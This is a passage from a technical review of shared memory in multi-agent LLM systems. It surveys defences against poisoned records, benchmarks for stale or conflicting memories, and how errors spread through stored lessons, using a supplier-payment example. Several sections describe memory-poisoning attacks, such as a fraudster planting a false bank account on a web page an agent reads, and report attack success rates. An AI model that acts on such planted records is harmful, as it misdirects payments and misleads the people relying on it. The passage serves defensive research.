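Sharma's (2026) *SMSR* also starts with signatures, but it relies on sampling rather than limits on authority to handle poisoned records written by legitimate users. Signing cut the success rate of attacks by outsiders who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. It did not protect against someone who planted a false record through ordinary use, because the system signed that record too.

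For those attacks, SMSR retrieves the 20 most relevant records and draws five of them at random, five separate times. A language model answers from each draw, another model judges the answers, and the majority verdict wins. One planted record has a 5/20 chance of being in any draw. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five is

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is an upper limit on the attack's success, because the model might not rely on the record even when it is in its context. Sharma observed a rate of 8.0% over 450 trials. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false record itself, the rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

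The guarantee weakens quickly as planted records accumulate. The limit rises to 40% with two planted records among the 20, and to 68% with three. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one and lowers accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. A-MemGuard, the consensus defence described earlier, did slightly better on the same attack, at 3.8%, but offers no guarantee.

Like A-MemGuard, SMSR can outvote an honest correction. If D's record is the only one of the 20 that gives 6135, it too will appear in a majority of draws only about 10% of the time. SMSR therefore works much better for company policies that many records repeat than for a correction that one agent has just made.

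### Biased answers and wrong labels

All these defences assume that the labels or signatures are correct when a record is written. Louck's rule of two limits the damage from one compromised source of confirmation, but a trusted tool that supplies a false account number on its own can still authorise a payment. Louck also acknowledges that an agent could assemble a dangerous value from several untrusted fragments without the system detecting it.

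TMA-NM doesn't block biased answers. An agent can still tell an employee that the supplier's account is 9020, as long as it shows the source. If the employee approves the payment without looking at the source, TMA-NM and the firewall will both allow it. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming, but a payment fraudster would probably try that next.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. A second model with no tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main model receives only a reference to what it found. The text itself reaches the main model only after a person or a verifying model has seen a display of the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and confirmed the value. Jiang and colleagues prove that untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what this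 display shows, and a proof checker has verified the single-user version of the proof. The person or model confirming the value can still make the wrong decision.

### Extending the rule to a shared store

Louck places memory shared across agents outside TMA-NM's scope. Xu and colleagues don't fully cover shared memory, Sharma leaves signing across agents to future work, and Ouyang and Hou evaluated MemLineage on a single host. A company applying these rules to agents A to D would have to add several things.

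The agents would need labels they can all rely on. MemLineage treats messages from agents on machines outside its control as external, so B could never act on A's record if A ran on such a machine. A shared store could authenticate each writer, but that would show only that A wrote 4471. Agents would also have to attach the source's saved response, as with the registry check described earlier, and the document system or the bank's registry would have to sign that response.

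The store would also have to control who can read what. Ding and colleagues hold that a write to shared memory may narrow the set of agents with access but must never silently widen it. *MAP-Graph* follows this principle by giving a derived record only the permissions that all its sources share. It made exactly the right decision on 73% of 2,700 synthetic tasks, and without its permission filter every unauthorised read that the researchers observed went through. But it clears its memory between tasks, so the test provides little evidence about records that last for weeks. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, keeps every record private until someone explicitly shares it.

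A record's authority would have to depend on its subject as well as its source. SAFE-Mem labels each claim with the strongest kind of claim its source may establish and the parties that authority covers. A supplier's website could then establish the supplier's opening hours but not change its bank account, and a contract with one supplier would have no authority over payments to another.

Promotions must also be reversible, but in TMA-NM a record that has gained authority never loses it. If the bank later withdraws its confirmation of an account, the record should lose the authority that depended on that confirmation. A designer could store each confirmation as a justification for the promotion, as Doyle's system stores justifications for beliefs, and withdraw the promotion when too few confirmations remain.

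PerMIT is the most developed proposal for sharing approvals so that each agent doesn't have to ask again about the same record. Each confirmation counts as an endorsement of the exact content for one tool, and each user or agent can endorse an item only once. After enough endorsements, the item is promoted, and others can use it without checking it. A rejection stops an item's promotion until a panel of later users has voted, but doesn't delete the item. In tests with up to 90 agents, no directly planted item was promoted, and the shared knowledge helped new agents with customer-service tasks. The guarantees for the shared version depend on assumptions about how accurate the checkers are and how many identities an attacker controls.

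PerMIT's approvals are too broad for payments, though. When it approves an account number for the payment tool, the approval isn't tied to a particular supplier, invoice or date. If the company approved 4471 in March, an agent could still pay it in July, after the supplier had moved to 6135, or use it for another supplier's invoice. For payments, a shared store would need something closer to Louck's single-use approvals, or at least approvals that name the supplier and expire when that supplier's account record changes.

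## Can agents recognise that a record no longer holds?

Most of the rules described so far apply only after somebody has found a conflict. For example, an approval that expires when a supplier's account record changes helps only if somebody notices the change.

Noticing takes at least four abilities, and a model can have some without the others:

- Spotting an explicit contradiction, such as two account numbers for one supplier.
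- Inferring that an event has made a record false without mentioning it. If the supplier's bank closes down, 4471 stops working, even though the news report contains no account number.
- Rejecting a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as "When does the payment to 4471 go out?"
- Choosing the right record when a search returns both the old one and the new one.

### Contradictions in plain sight

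The easiest test requires almost no judgement. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, whose conflict task gives an agent a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones. The prompt includes the rule that higher-numbered facts are newer. With lists of about 262,000 tokens, the best model, GPT-5 mini, answered 78% of single-fact questions correctly. It scored 28% on questions that combine several facts, such as where somebody's spouse died, and no other system scored above 7% on these. Mem0 scored 18% on single-fact questions and 2% on those combining several facts.

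Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the list. The reasoning model o4-mini got 80% of the combined questions right when the list was 6,000 tokens long and 14% when it was 32,000 tokens long.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports newer scores on the two shorter lists, with 100% on single facts at both lengths but 28% and 17% on combinations. These scores depend on whether the right answer appears among the top ten search results, so they mostly measure retrieval. The paper also cites Reddy and Challaram, who gained 10.8 points by having ordinary code pick the highest-numbered fact instead of asking a model to do it. When a number or date settles a conflict, code should probably make the choice.

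In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicting figures in document sets for legal due diligence, then asked agents for an ordinary report on red flags. The models included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents working alone flagged 16.2% of the conflicts. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to workers, the team read both conflicting figures more often but flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts. Teams did best when the lead could choose whether to delegate, but they still missed three quarters of the conflicts.

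Much of the loss happened when workers reported to the lead. They passed on both figures in only 35.2% of the cases where they had collectively read both. When both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of conflicts if one worker had reported both and 17.1% if they came from different workers. The second group had only 35 conflicts, but single agents did almost equally well on both groups, so splitting the figures between workers probably caused much of the drop. The supplier example is split in the same way, with A reporting 4471 and D reporting 6135.

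As with Kumiho, a shared memory can bring the two numbers together only if it stores them under the same heading. In a test of *MoM* (2026), a memory design that stores facts under headings, the shortest MemoryAgentBench list had 239 distinct headings, but the model that extracted the facts created 346. Merging similar headings still left 307.

### Events that invalidate a record without mentioning it

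*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts that are never stated outright. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. The messages don't contradict each other, but an assistant planning this week's commute shouldn't suggest cycling.

Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios. Language models wrote them and human experts checked them. The researchers placed each pair of messages among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as in the example of the broken leg and the commute. Each scenario has three tests: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that assumes it does, and an ordinary request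 that depends on the new situation.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure is for conflicts within one attribute and the second is for conflicts between linked attributes.

| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
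| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 53 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 24 / 8 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 7 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The last four systems are memory stores running on GPT-4o mini, an older model that scored 8.7% without a memory store, given a shortened history. Most of the stores added little or nothing to that score.

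The researchers examined LightMem, the best of the existing stores. In 60.5% of cases, the old record was among the three that LightMem recalled to compare with the new message. The model judged that only 3.3% of those old records needed updating, so a rule for resolving conflicts, however good, would hardly ever have run.

Chao and colleagues' own remedy, CUPMem, sorts records into categories such as health and routine. When a message changes one category, a model also searches the categories that the change might affect and decides whether to keep each old record, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The agent then answers from the active records and treats stale ones only as history. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*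 describes CUPMem as a prototype aimed at STALE, not a general-purpose memory.

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested CUPMem in a setting closer to shared memory and compared it with their own system, also called TRACE. One agent leaves a team, four others change the situation, and the first agent returns with its old records. TRACE searches for events during the absence that might undermine a record, then has a model check each suspected pair of event and record. On 60 linked-attribute episodes, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE. When the updates were explicit, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

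### Requests that assume the old fact

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly. On same-attribute conflicts, its score fell from 92% to 30% when a request assumed the fact was still true. LightMem failed 99% of these requests even when its search had found the new evidence.

In a shared memory, the assumption may come from another agent, as with B's plan to pay 4471. CUPMem handles such requests much better because it blocks assumptions based on stale records. PACMI, described earlier, does something similar when it checks each question before answering.

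### True updates and later falsehoods

An agent that notices a conflict may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 users over four years, with an average of 52 sessions and 124 questions per user. Some facts changed, such as where a user lived. Others, such as a birthplace, stayed the same, but a later session contained a false statement about them. A third group depended on circumstances, such as a preference for coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

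The researchers tested six memory systems, using GPT-5 mini wherever a system needed a model. The last column shows how often each system recognised that the history contained contradictory statements about an unchanging fact.

| System | True update | Later false statement | Depends on circumstances | Contradiction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 23.6% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 20.3% |
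| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 6.9% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 20.8% |

LangMem was best at following true updates and tied for worst at resisting false ones, as one would expect of a system that favours new information. Memobase gave the right answer about unchanging facts 41.7% of the time but recognised the contradiction in only 6.9% of cases, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a system has recognised a contradiction. Every system also performed worse as the conflicting statements moved further apart.

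Tao and colleagues recommend storing each record's time, source and conditions, ranking search results by whether they are still valid, and adding a check before the agent answers. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

### Choosing between records after retrieval

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where an agent gives too much weight to what a user once believed or preferred. Its tasks include following a changed preference and choosing verified evidence over a remembered opinion. In tests of Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem with the small model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

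When preferences had changed, A-Mem retrieved both the old and new versions in 98.6% of cases but answered correctly in only 24.1% of those. Mem0 was right 53.1% of the time when it retrieved only the new version and 26.4% when it retrieved both. The two Mem0 figures cover different questions, some of which may have been harder.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether models use the current fact when an outdated one appears beside it. The researchers gave two models 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench's conflict task, each with four statements that always included the current fact. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B.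 All 50 errors repeated the outdated value, even though the researchers had stated in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer.

Better search can make agents worse at handling outdated records. In *StaleBench* (2026), one change to the search put the current record first 97.3% of the time, but the model's score fell to 57.3% because other versions of the same fact filled the remaining places in the results. Merging the versions raised the score to 90.0%.

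These results show the limits of a rule enforced only when records are written. Suppose the store correctly marks 4471 as superseded when D writes 6135. If a search still returns both numbers, the payment agent still has to choose which account to pay. The store therefore also has to apply the rule when records are read, by leaving superseded ones out of ordinary searches, as MemClaw does. The payment tool should also refuse any account that isn't current. Mem0's 53.1% with only the new version suggests that hiding old records won't prevent every error.

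Retrieval still matters. The 61% to 62% figure comes from a benchmark designed to test what happens after retrieval, but on four other benchmarks, including STALE, Xiang and colleagues found that most errors came from missing evidence. Tao and colleagues found the same for most systems in MemConflict.

### Showing the conflict before acting

If agents can't reliably choose between conflicting records, they could show the conflict to someone who can. *Operative Contexts*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes stored memory from operative context, the information that guides an agent's behaviour. A store can hold the right record while the agent acts on a wrong one. The paper calls this "silent contextual misalignment" when the user can't see it happening. It argues that agents need ways to decide which conflicts to raise before they act, and proposes stress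 tests for skills such as revising after a conflict and preserving uncertainty.

The argument for showing people conflicting records is strongest when an action is hard to undo. An employee who sees "contract: 4471, registry: 6135" before a payment can ring the supplier, but one who sees only "invoice paid" won't learn of the problem until the supplier complains.

In interviews for *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing what coding agents remember, 12 developers said they couldn't see which memory an agent was following as it worked. No participant kept the memory up to date continuously, so people probably wouldn't read a page of unresolved conflicts left for them to review later. They are more likely to read a warning that appears when the agent acts.

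*LatticeMind* (2026), a memory for teams of agents, provides some of what such a warning needs. It lists contested records separately from the current state, so an agent can see that a number is in dispute.

Asking the agent to reconsider does not work well. When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?", average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points across four set-ups. A general warning to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but made the agent worse at using valid preferences.

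The main objection is that an agent can't show a conflict it hasn't noticed. Employees would also learn to click through frequent warnings. An agent could limit the warnings by raising a conflict only when the competing records would lead to different actions. For example, it would raise a conflict between two account numbers, but usually not between two spellings of the supplier's street.

### How much weight the tests can bear

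Most of these conflicts are artificial. Language models wrote most of the material in STALE and MemConflict, and some of the scenarios are debatable. In one STALE example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. In MemoryAgentBench, the new facts are deliberately false, so a model that prefers the old fact may be relying on its training. This would be less of a problem with facts the model hadn't seen in training, such as an unfamiliar account number.

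Few of the tests include source reliability as a factor. In MemConflict, the first statement about an unchanging fact is always the true one. A program could therefore get both unchanging and changing facts right by keeping the first value for facts like birthplace and the latest for facts like address, without considering who said what. Singh's simulations for Nous did vary reliability, but in scenarios written for that purpose.

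*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) comes closer to the supplier example. Its rule scores each claim by its recency, its evidence and its source's track record, and keeps both claims when their scores are within 0.05 of each other. On real rumours from Twitter, the rule was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for last-write-wins, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule did better on synthetic data. The experiments start with the competing claims already grouped, so they don't test whether an agent would have noticed the conflict.

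Scores go out of date quickly and depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on STALE's linked-attribute conflicts. Xiong and colleagues later gave similar conflicts to Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, which scored 70.3% with the best existing method and 88.8% with TRACE. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Rules that work when nobody notices

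Limits on what a record may authorise depend least on agents detecting conflicts. If a number from a web page can never release a payment, it doesn't matter whether any agent has noticed that 9020 conflicts with 4471. Like TMA-NM, though, these limits still allow a payment to 4471 after the supplier has moved. A registry lookup before every payment handles that case, also without requiring an agent to notice a conflict in memory.

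Keeping old records also lets someone reverse a mistake after discovering it, even if agents are poor at detecting outdated records. Last-write-wins needs no judgement if every agent writes to the same named field, but it fails when agents file the same fact under different headings.

The other rules are more vulnerable to missed conflicts. AGM revision requires knowing which beliefs are incompatible, and evidence weighing requires knowing which reports concern the same fact. The links stored in truth maintenance would help with conflicts like STALE's only if somebody had recorded that the commute depended on the user's health.

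### A test for automatic overwriting

A store that overwrites automatically has to avoid false alarms as well as missed conflicts. Suppose it compares 10,000 pairs of records a month and 100 of them really conflict. A detector that catches 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs would flag 90 real conflicts and 198 false ones. More than two thirds of the resulting overwrites would destroy a record when there was no conflict. STALE can't reveal this problem because every scenario contains a real conflict, so a system that treated all old records as unreliable could do well on its direct questions.

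High overall accuracy can also hide a failure to distinguish valid records from stale ones. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests with a Qwen model, a policy that discarded everything the returning agent remembered scored 96.4% overall, against 94.3% for TRACE. That policy kept none of the valid records, while TRACE kept 96.0% of them and rejected 98.8% of the stale ones.

Jlassi and colleagues offer a better measure, the incorrect-overwrite rate, which is the share of decisions in which the right value was available but the rule chose a wrong one. They also report coverage, the share of cases that the rule decides. On their synthetic benchmark, last-write-wins had an incorrect-overwrite rate of 23.3% at 96.6% coverage. Their more cautious rule had a rate of 12.7%, which is still far too high for bank accounts, at 57.7% coverage.

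A convincing test would use logs from a working memory store, and people would establish the true values by checking the original sources. The test should include many similar records that don't conflict, along with true corrections from weak sources and false corrections from strong ones. The detector would have to find the conflicts itself, and the researchers would report missed conflicts, false alarms, incorrect overwrites and coverage separately for each kind of record.

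To be 95% confident that fewer than one overwrite in 1,000 is wrong, a company would need to test about 3,000 overwrites and find no errors. Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, a store making 10,000 overwrites a year could lose ten correct records. That may be acceptable for delivery preferences, but for account numbers the store should keep the old value and have the payment tool check the registry. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since either could change the error rate.

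## How honest errors spread through memory

Checking records takes time and money, so the value of correcting a wrong one promptly depends on how much damage it does while it stays in the store. That damage can be considerable even without an attacker.

An honest error can spread from task to task through the notes agents keep about their work. Suppose A misread the contract and 4471 was never the supplier's account. B plans a payment to 4471, another agent sends the money, and the bank accepts the transfer because 4471 is a real account that belongs to somebody else. The agent that sent it then records that it paid the March invoice to 4471 and that the transfer went through. When the April invoice arrives, an agent looking up how to pay the supplier finds a payment that seems to have worked and copies it.

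Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways an error can spread. An agent reuses an error when it retrieves the faulty record and acts on it. It reproduces the error when it reads about tasks that the error influenced and writes a new general lesson containing the same mistake. After several payments to 4471, an agent might write that contracts are reliable for account numbers and nobody needs to check the registry. This lesson doesn't mention 4471, applies to every supplier, and stays in the store after someone corrects A's record.

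### Agents copy their past work, right or wrong

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, reuse past work. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stores past tasks along with what it did, and before starting a new task, it retrieves one to four similar ones as examples.

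Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right and does harm when it was wrong.

The researchers gave each agent 100 or 180 records to start with and varied what it could add. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right:

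| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every task than when they added nothing. The hospital agent got 87% of its tasks wrong when it stored them all, so most of what it added was wrong. The strict check in the last row would be expensive in practice, because it stands in for a person who reviews every task. The cheaper check by a language model let through enough errors that the driving agent did worse than with its original memory.

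These figures combine the harm from errors with the benefit of having more examples. To separate the two, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start. When it stored everything or relied on the language model's approval, the gap widened during the run, as one would expect if errors accumulate. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored paths than with the corrected ones.

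### When a mistake becomes a general lesson

Many agents store lessons as well as past tasks. Wang and colleagues compared memories of past tasks, of lessons, and of both with their own design, Anti-Persistence, which stores only tasks and outcomes. The agent can write guidance for a new task from similar past tasks, and it discards the guidance afterwards. A selector uses earlier results to decide whether to write guidance and whether to base it on successes or failures.

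The researchers tested three open-weight models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each agent had ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then faced tasks it hadn't practised on. Average success was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with past tasks alone, 49.3% with both tasks and lessons, and 49.0% with lessons alone. Adding lessons to the stored tasks therefore lowered average success by about four percentage points.

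In a more direct test, agents wrote guidance in the same way but either stored it or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four set-ups. With Llama-4-Scout, agents succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when they discarded their guidance and 26.7% when they stored it. With the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains from discarding guidance were only 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping.

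This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but weaker evidence that they do so by reproducing errors, because a sound lesson can also do harm if an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. To look for reproduced errors, Wang and colleagues traced which old lessons the agent could see during the tasks that produced each new one. They flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least five points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that didn't. In most of six set-ups, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. However, hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents would retrieve both the old and the new lessons for them and fail for other reasons. The researchers treat the result as an association and don't give the sizes of the groups.

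Another of their tests suggests that a wrong lesson may do little direct harm. On 30 office-style tasks in simulated apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons and 40% with useful ones. With versions of the useful lessons that contained a wrong rule, it succeeded 20% of the time, which is one task fewer than with no lessons.

Wang and colleagues break reproduction into three probabilities:

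- q, the chance that a new lesson draws on a task that a bad lesson was present for.
- α, the chance that the new lesson is then bad too.
- η, the chance that the store accepts it.

Multiplying q, α and η gives the chance that a new lesson is a stored bad lesson with a bad ancestor. If q is 0.3, α is 0.5 and η is 0.8, that chance is 12%. Deleting the original lesson keeps it out of future tasks, but q stays above zero because the records of earlier tasks remain. A store can reduce q to zero by excluding those records too, provided it logged which lessons each task used. Anti-Persistence sets η to zero, although bad guidance can still affect the stored tasks.

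Screening lessons before storing them reduces η while still keeping some lessons in memory. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new lesson on the shopping benchmark, the success rate with a lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But Anti-Persistence scored 56.0% in the same test, and adding the vetted lessons to it lowered its score to 44.0%.

### Following a single error to the answer

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the damage more directly by inserting known errors. They altered records in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images, replayed the rest of the conversation, and asked questions that the assistant had previously answered correctly. Replaying a conversation can itself change a model's answers, so they also ran a control in which they only reordered the sentences in the same records.

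When a record contained a plausible wrong value, 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2% in the control. In 80% of cases, ordinary updates had not removed the wrong value by the end of the conversation. The assistant quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers, so asking it for evidence would usually have made a wrong answer look better supported.

Wrong values added 68 points to the failure rate when no other evidence was available, but only 10 when another record or image still supported the correct answer. Before D checks the registry, the store has no other evidence about the supplier's account, because everything in it that mentions 4471 comes from A's reading of the contract.

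The assistant was also bad at finding these errors. When asked to check its own answers without being told which were wrong, it reported no problem in two thirds of the cases where a value had been altered. Jiang and colleagues point out that if every record and every earlier version gives the same wrong value, any check against memory will pass, so the correction has to come from outside memory.

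An agent's memory can stay wrong even when the agent can see evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every step. One summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, although the agent could see that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the substance. A later one got the room wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved, and the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The researchers selected this single run afterwards, so it isn't evidence of how often corrections are lost, but it does show that a correction stored only in a summary can be lost at the next rewrite.

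Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. They looked for cases where an agent kept relying on an old fact despite evidence that it no longer applied, leading to a failed task, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. A language model proposed 60 cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. This suggests that the problem is fairly common, although most of the sessions involved one family of agents and the count doesn't give the share of sessions affected.

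### Stores that correct themselves

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a store full of errors sometimes recovers without help. They gave an agent ten records of one figure about an invented company, nine with the same wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, never deleting anything.

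In eight of the first 15 runs, the share of false records fell from 90% to 31% or less. Recovery was less common in a larger set of 220 runs, where 39 stores recovered, 173 ended up mostly false, and eight finished in between. The outcome depended on the model. Qwen3-8B ended with a mostly false store in all 44 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in all 20.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let f be the false share of a store with n records, and g the chance that the agent's next answer is false. Each step then changes f by about

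(g − f)/n

A store that is 90% false therefore tends to get cleaner if the agent gives a false answer less than 90% of the time.

The formula also shows when a small amount of error is dangerous. When the false share f is small, the agent has about an 8f chance of reading a false record among its eight. The false share then grows if the agent copies a lone false record more than one time in eight, and shrinks if it copies less often. A store with few errors is therefore safe with some models and unsafe with others, even if the models never make new mistakes.

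A model's prior knowledge also affects how often it repeats a false record. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real facts. When all the records the agent read were false, models repeated the falsehood 41% of the time when their prior knowledge of the fact was strongest and 71% when it was weakest. For the invented company, they repeated it almost every time. A supplier's account number is much more like the invented figure, because a model has no prior knowledge to check it against, so agents probably won't correct false records in a payment memory on their own.

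The same study provides the most direct evidence for correcting errors early. The researchers gave each store a fixed number of guaranteed true records and varied when they arrived. Of 15 stores, three ended up mostly false when the true records came first, five when they were spread evenly, and six when they came last. Without these records, seven did. The order was the same in larger samples. To see why, suppose a store gets 15 true records. If it already has ten records, nine of them false, the false share drops from 90% to 36%. If it already has 145 records, all but one of them false, the share drops only from 99% to 90%.

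Accepting only answers that agreed with most of the store's records made matters worse. The store ended up more than 99% false with every model, because once most records were false, the rule excluded true answers.

Chen and colleagues' main experiments used random retrieval, but real agents search by similarity. When one record in ten was false at the start, switching to similarity search lowered the share of stores that ended up mostly false by 50 percentage points, so at least half had ended up that way under random retrieval. When nine in ten were false at the start, the switch raised the share by 7 points. The store in these experiments only adds records, so the results don't carry over to one that replaces them.

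### Whether to delete, replace or withdraw

Deleting a record is the easiest remedy once someone knows it is wrong. Peng and colleagues tested how well deletion works with GPT-5.6-sol on 150 coding cases. The agent had to act in 125 of them and should have stopped in the other 25. In each case, they changed one record the agent relied on, such as whether a code branch is protected from being overwritten, and left everything else the same.

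| The record | Correct and safe outcomes | Required actions completed | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

One wrong record halved the rate of correct and safe outcomes. Deleting it prevented most of the unsafe actions but recovered less than a sixth of that loss, because the agent then lacked a fact it needed and usually didn't look it up. Telling agents to look for current information wasn't enough either. In a separate comparison where the wrong record stayed in memory, agents with this instruction checked in 105 of 150 cases and got only 42.0% right.

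StateWise, the researchers' own system, replaces the record. Before an action with outside effects, it changes or removes one record at a time and checks whether the agent's plan changes. If the plan does change, it compares that record with the current files or settings, or asks the developer if only a person can know the answer. Then it writes the corrected value, keeps the old one as history, and has the agent plan again. In 32 sequences of four tasks, where only the memory carried over from one task to the next, agents with a repaired record completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely. Agents with the wrong record completed 1.0%, and those with no memory completed none.

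StateWise did better than the agent with a correct record, so some of its advantage must come from the extra checks. The 42-point gap between the first two rows is a better measure of the value of the right record. The cases also favour replacement, because each depended on a single record and StateWise could look up most of the answers and get others from a simulated developer. Jiang and colleagues' experiments point the same way under different conditions. Removing a fact from memory raised the failure rate by 25 points over the control, while a wrong value raised it by 43. When they restored the right fact in 267 cases where the altered memory had led to a wrong answer, 209 answers became correct. Only three stayed wrong because of the error, and the other 55 were due to chance or also occurred in the control.

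Deletion works better when records are interchangeable. An agent with hundreds of similar examples loses little when one is deleted, whereas a supplier may have only one account. Xiong and colleagues had their agents delete any stored task that had been used at least five times and had led to poor results. When the strict check judged those results, all three agents improved, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. When a language model judged them, the same rule lowered the driving agent's score by 3 points and the network agent's by 7.6, because good examples were sometimes removed. Wang and colleagues tested a memory of lessons that regularly deleted the worst-performing fifth. It averaged 46.7%, slightly below the 49.0% of a memory that kept all its lessons, though the two also differed in how they wrote and searched for lessons.

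Deleting or replacing A's record does not correct B's plan. Ding and colleagues list five properties that a persistent memory should preserve, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. There is less evidence for withdrawing derived records than for replacement, but it is consistent. Withdrawal helped in Chae and colleagues' simulation and, less clearly, in the PACMI experiments. Neither study followed an error through several rounds of new lessons, where withdrawal should matter most.

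The case for replacing a memory is therefore strongest when someone can check the correct value. In the supplier example, that means making 6135 the current account. If D had found only that 4471 was wrong, the store should block payments to it until an agent or a person finds the right number. In either case, B's plan and the notes of past payments need checking before anyone uses them as a guide. The lesson that nobody needs to check the registry will be the hardest to find, because a search for 4471 won't return it. The store can find it only if the agent that wrote the lesson linked it to the payments it came from.

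## How long planted records last

An attacker can deliberately plant a false record like the one A created by misreading a contract. Suppose a fraudster put 9020 on the web page that agent C read in April. No money goes astray until May, and the agent that sends it may never have opened a web page. The log of that payment shows an ordinary invoice, a lookup in the company's own memory and a transfer. The fraudster's text appears only in the log of C's April session.

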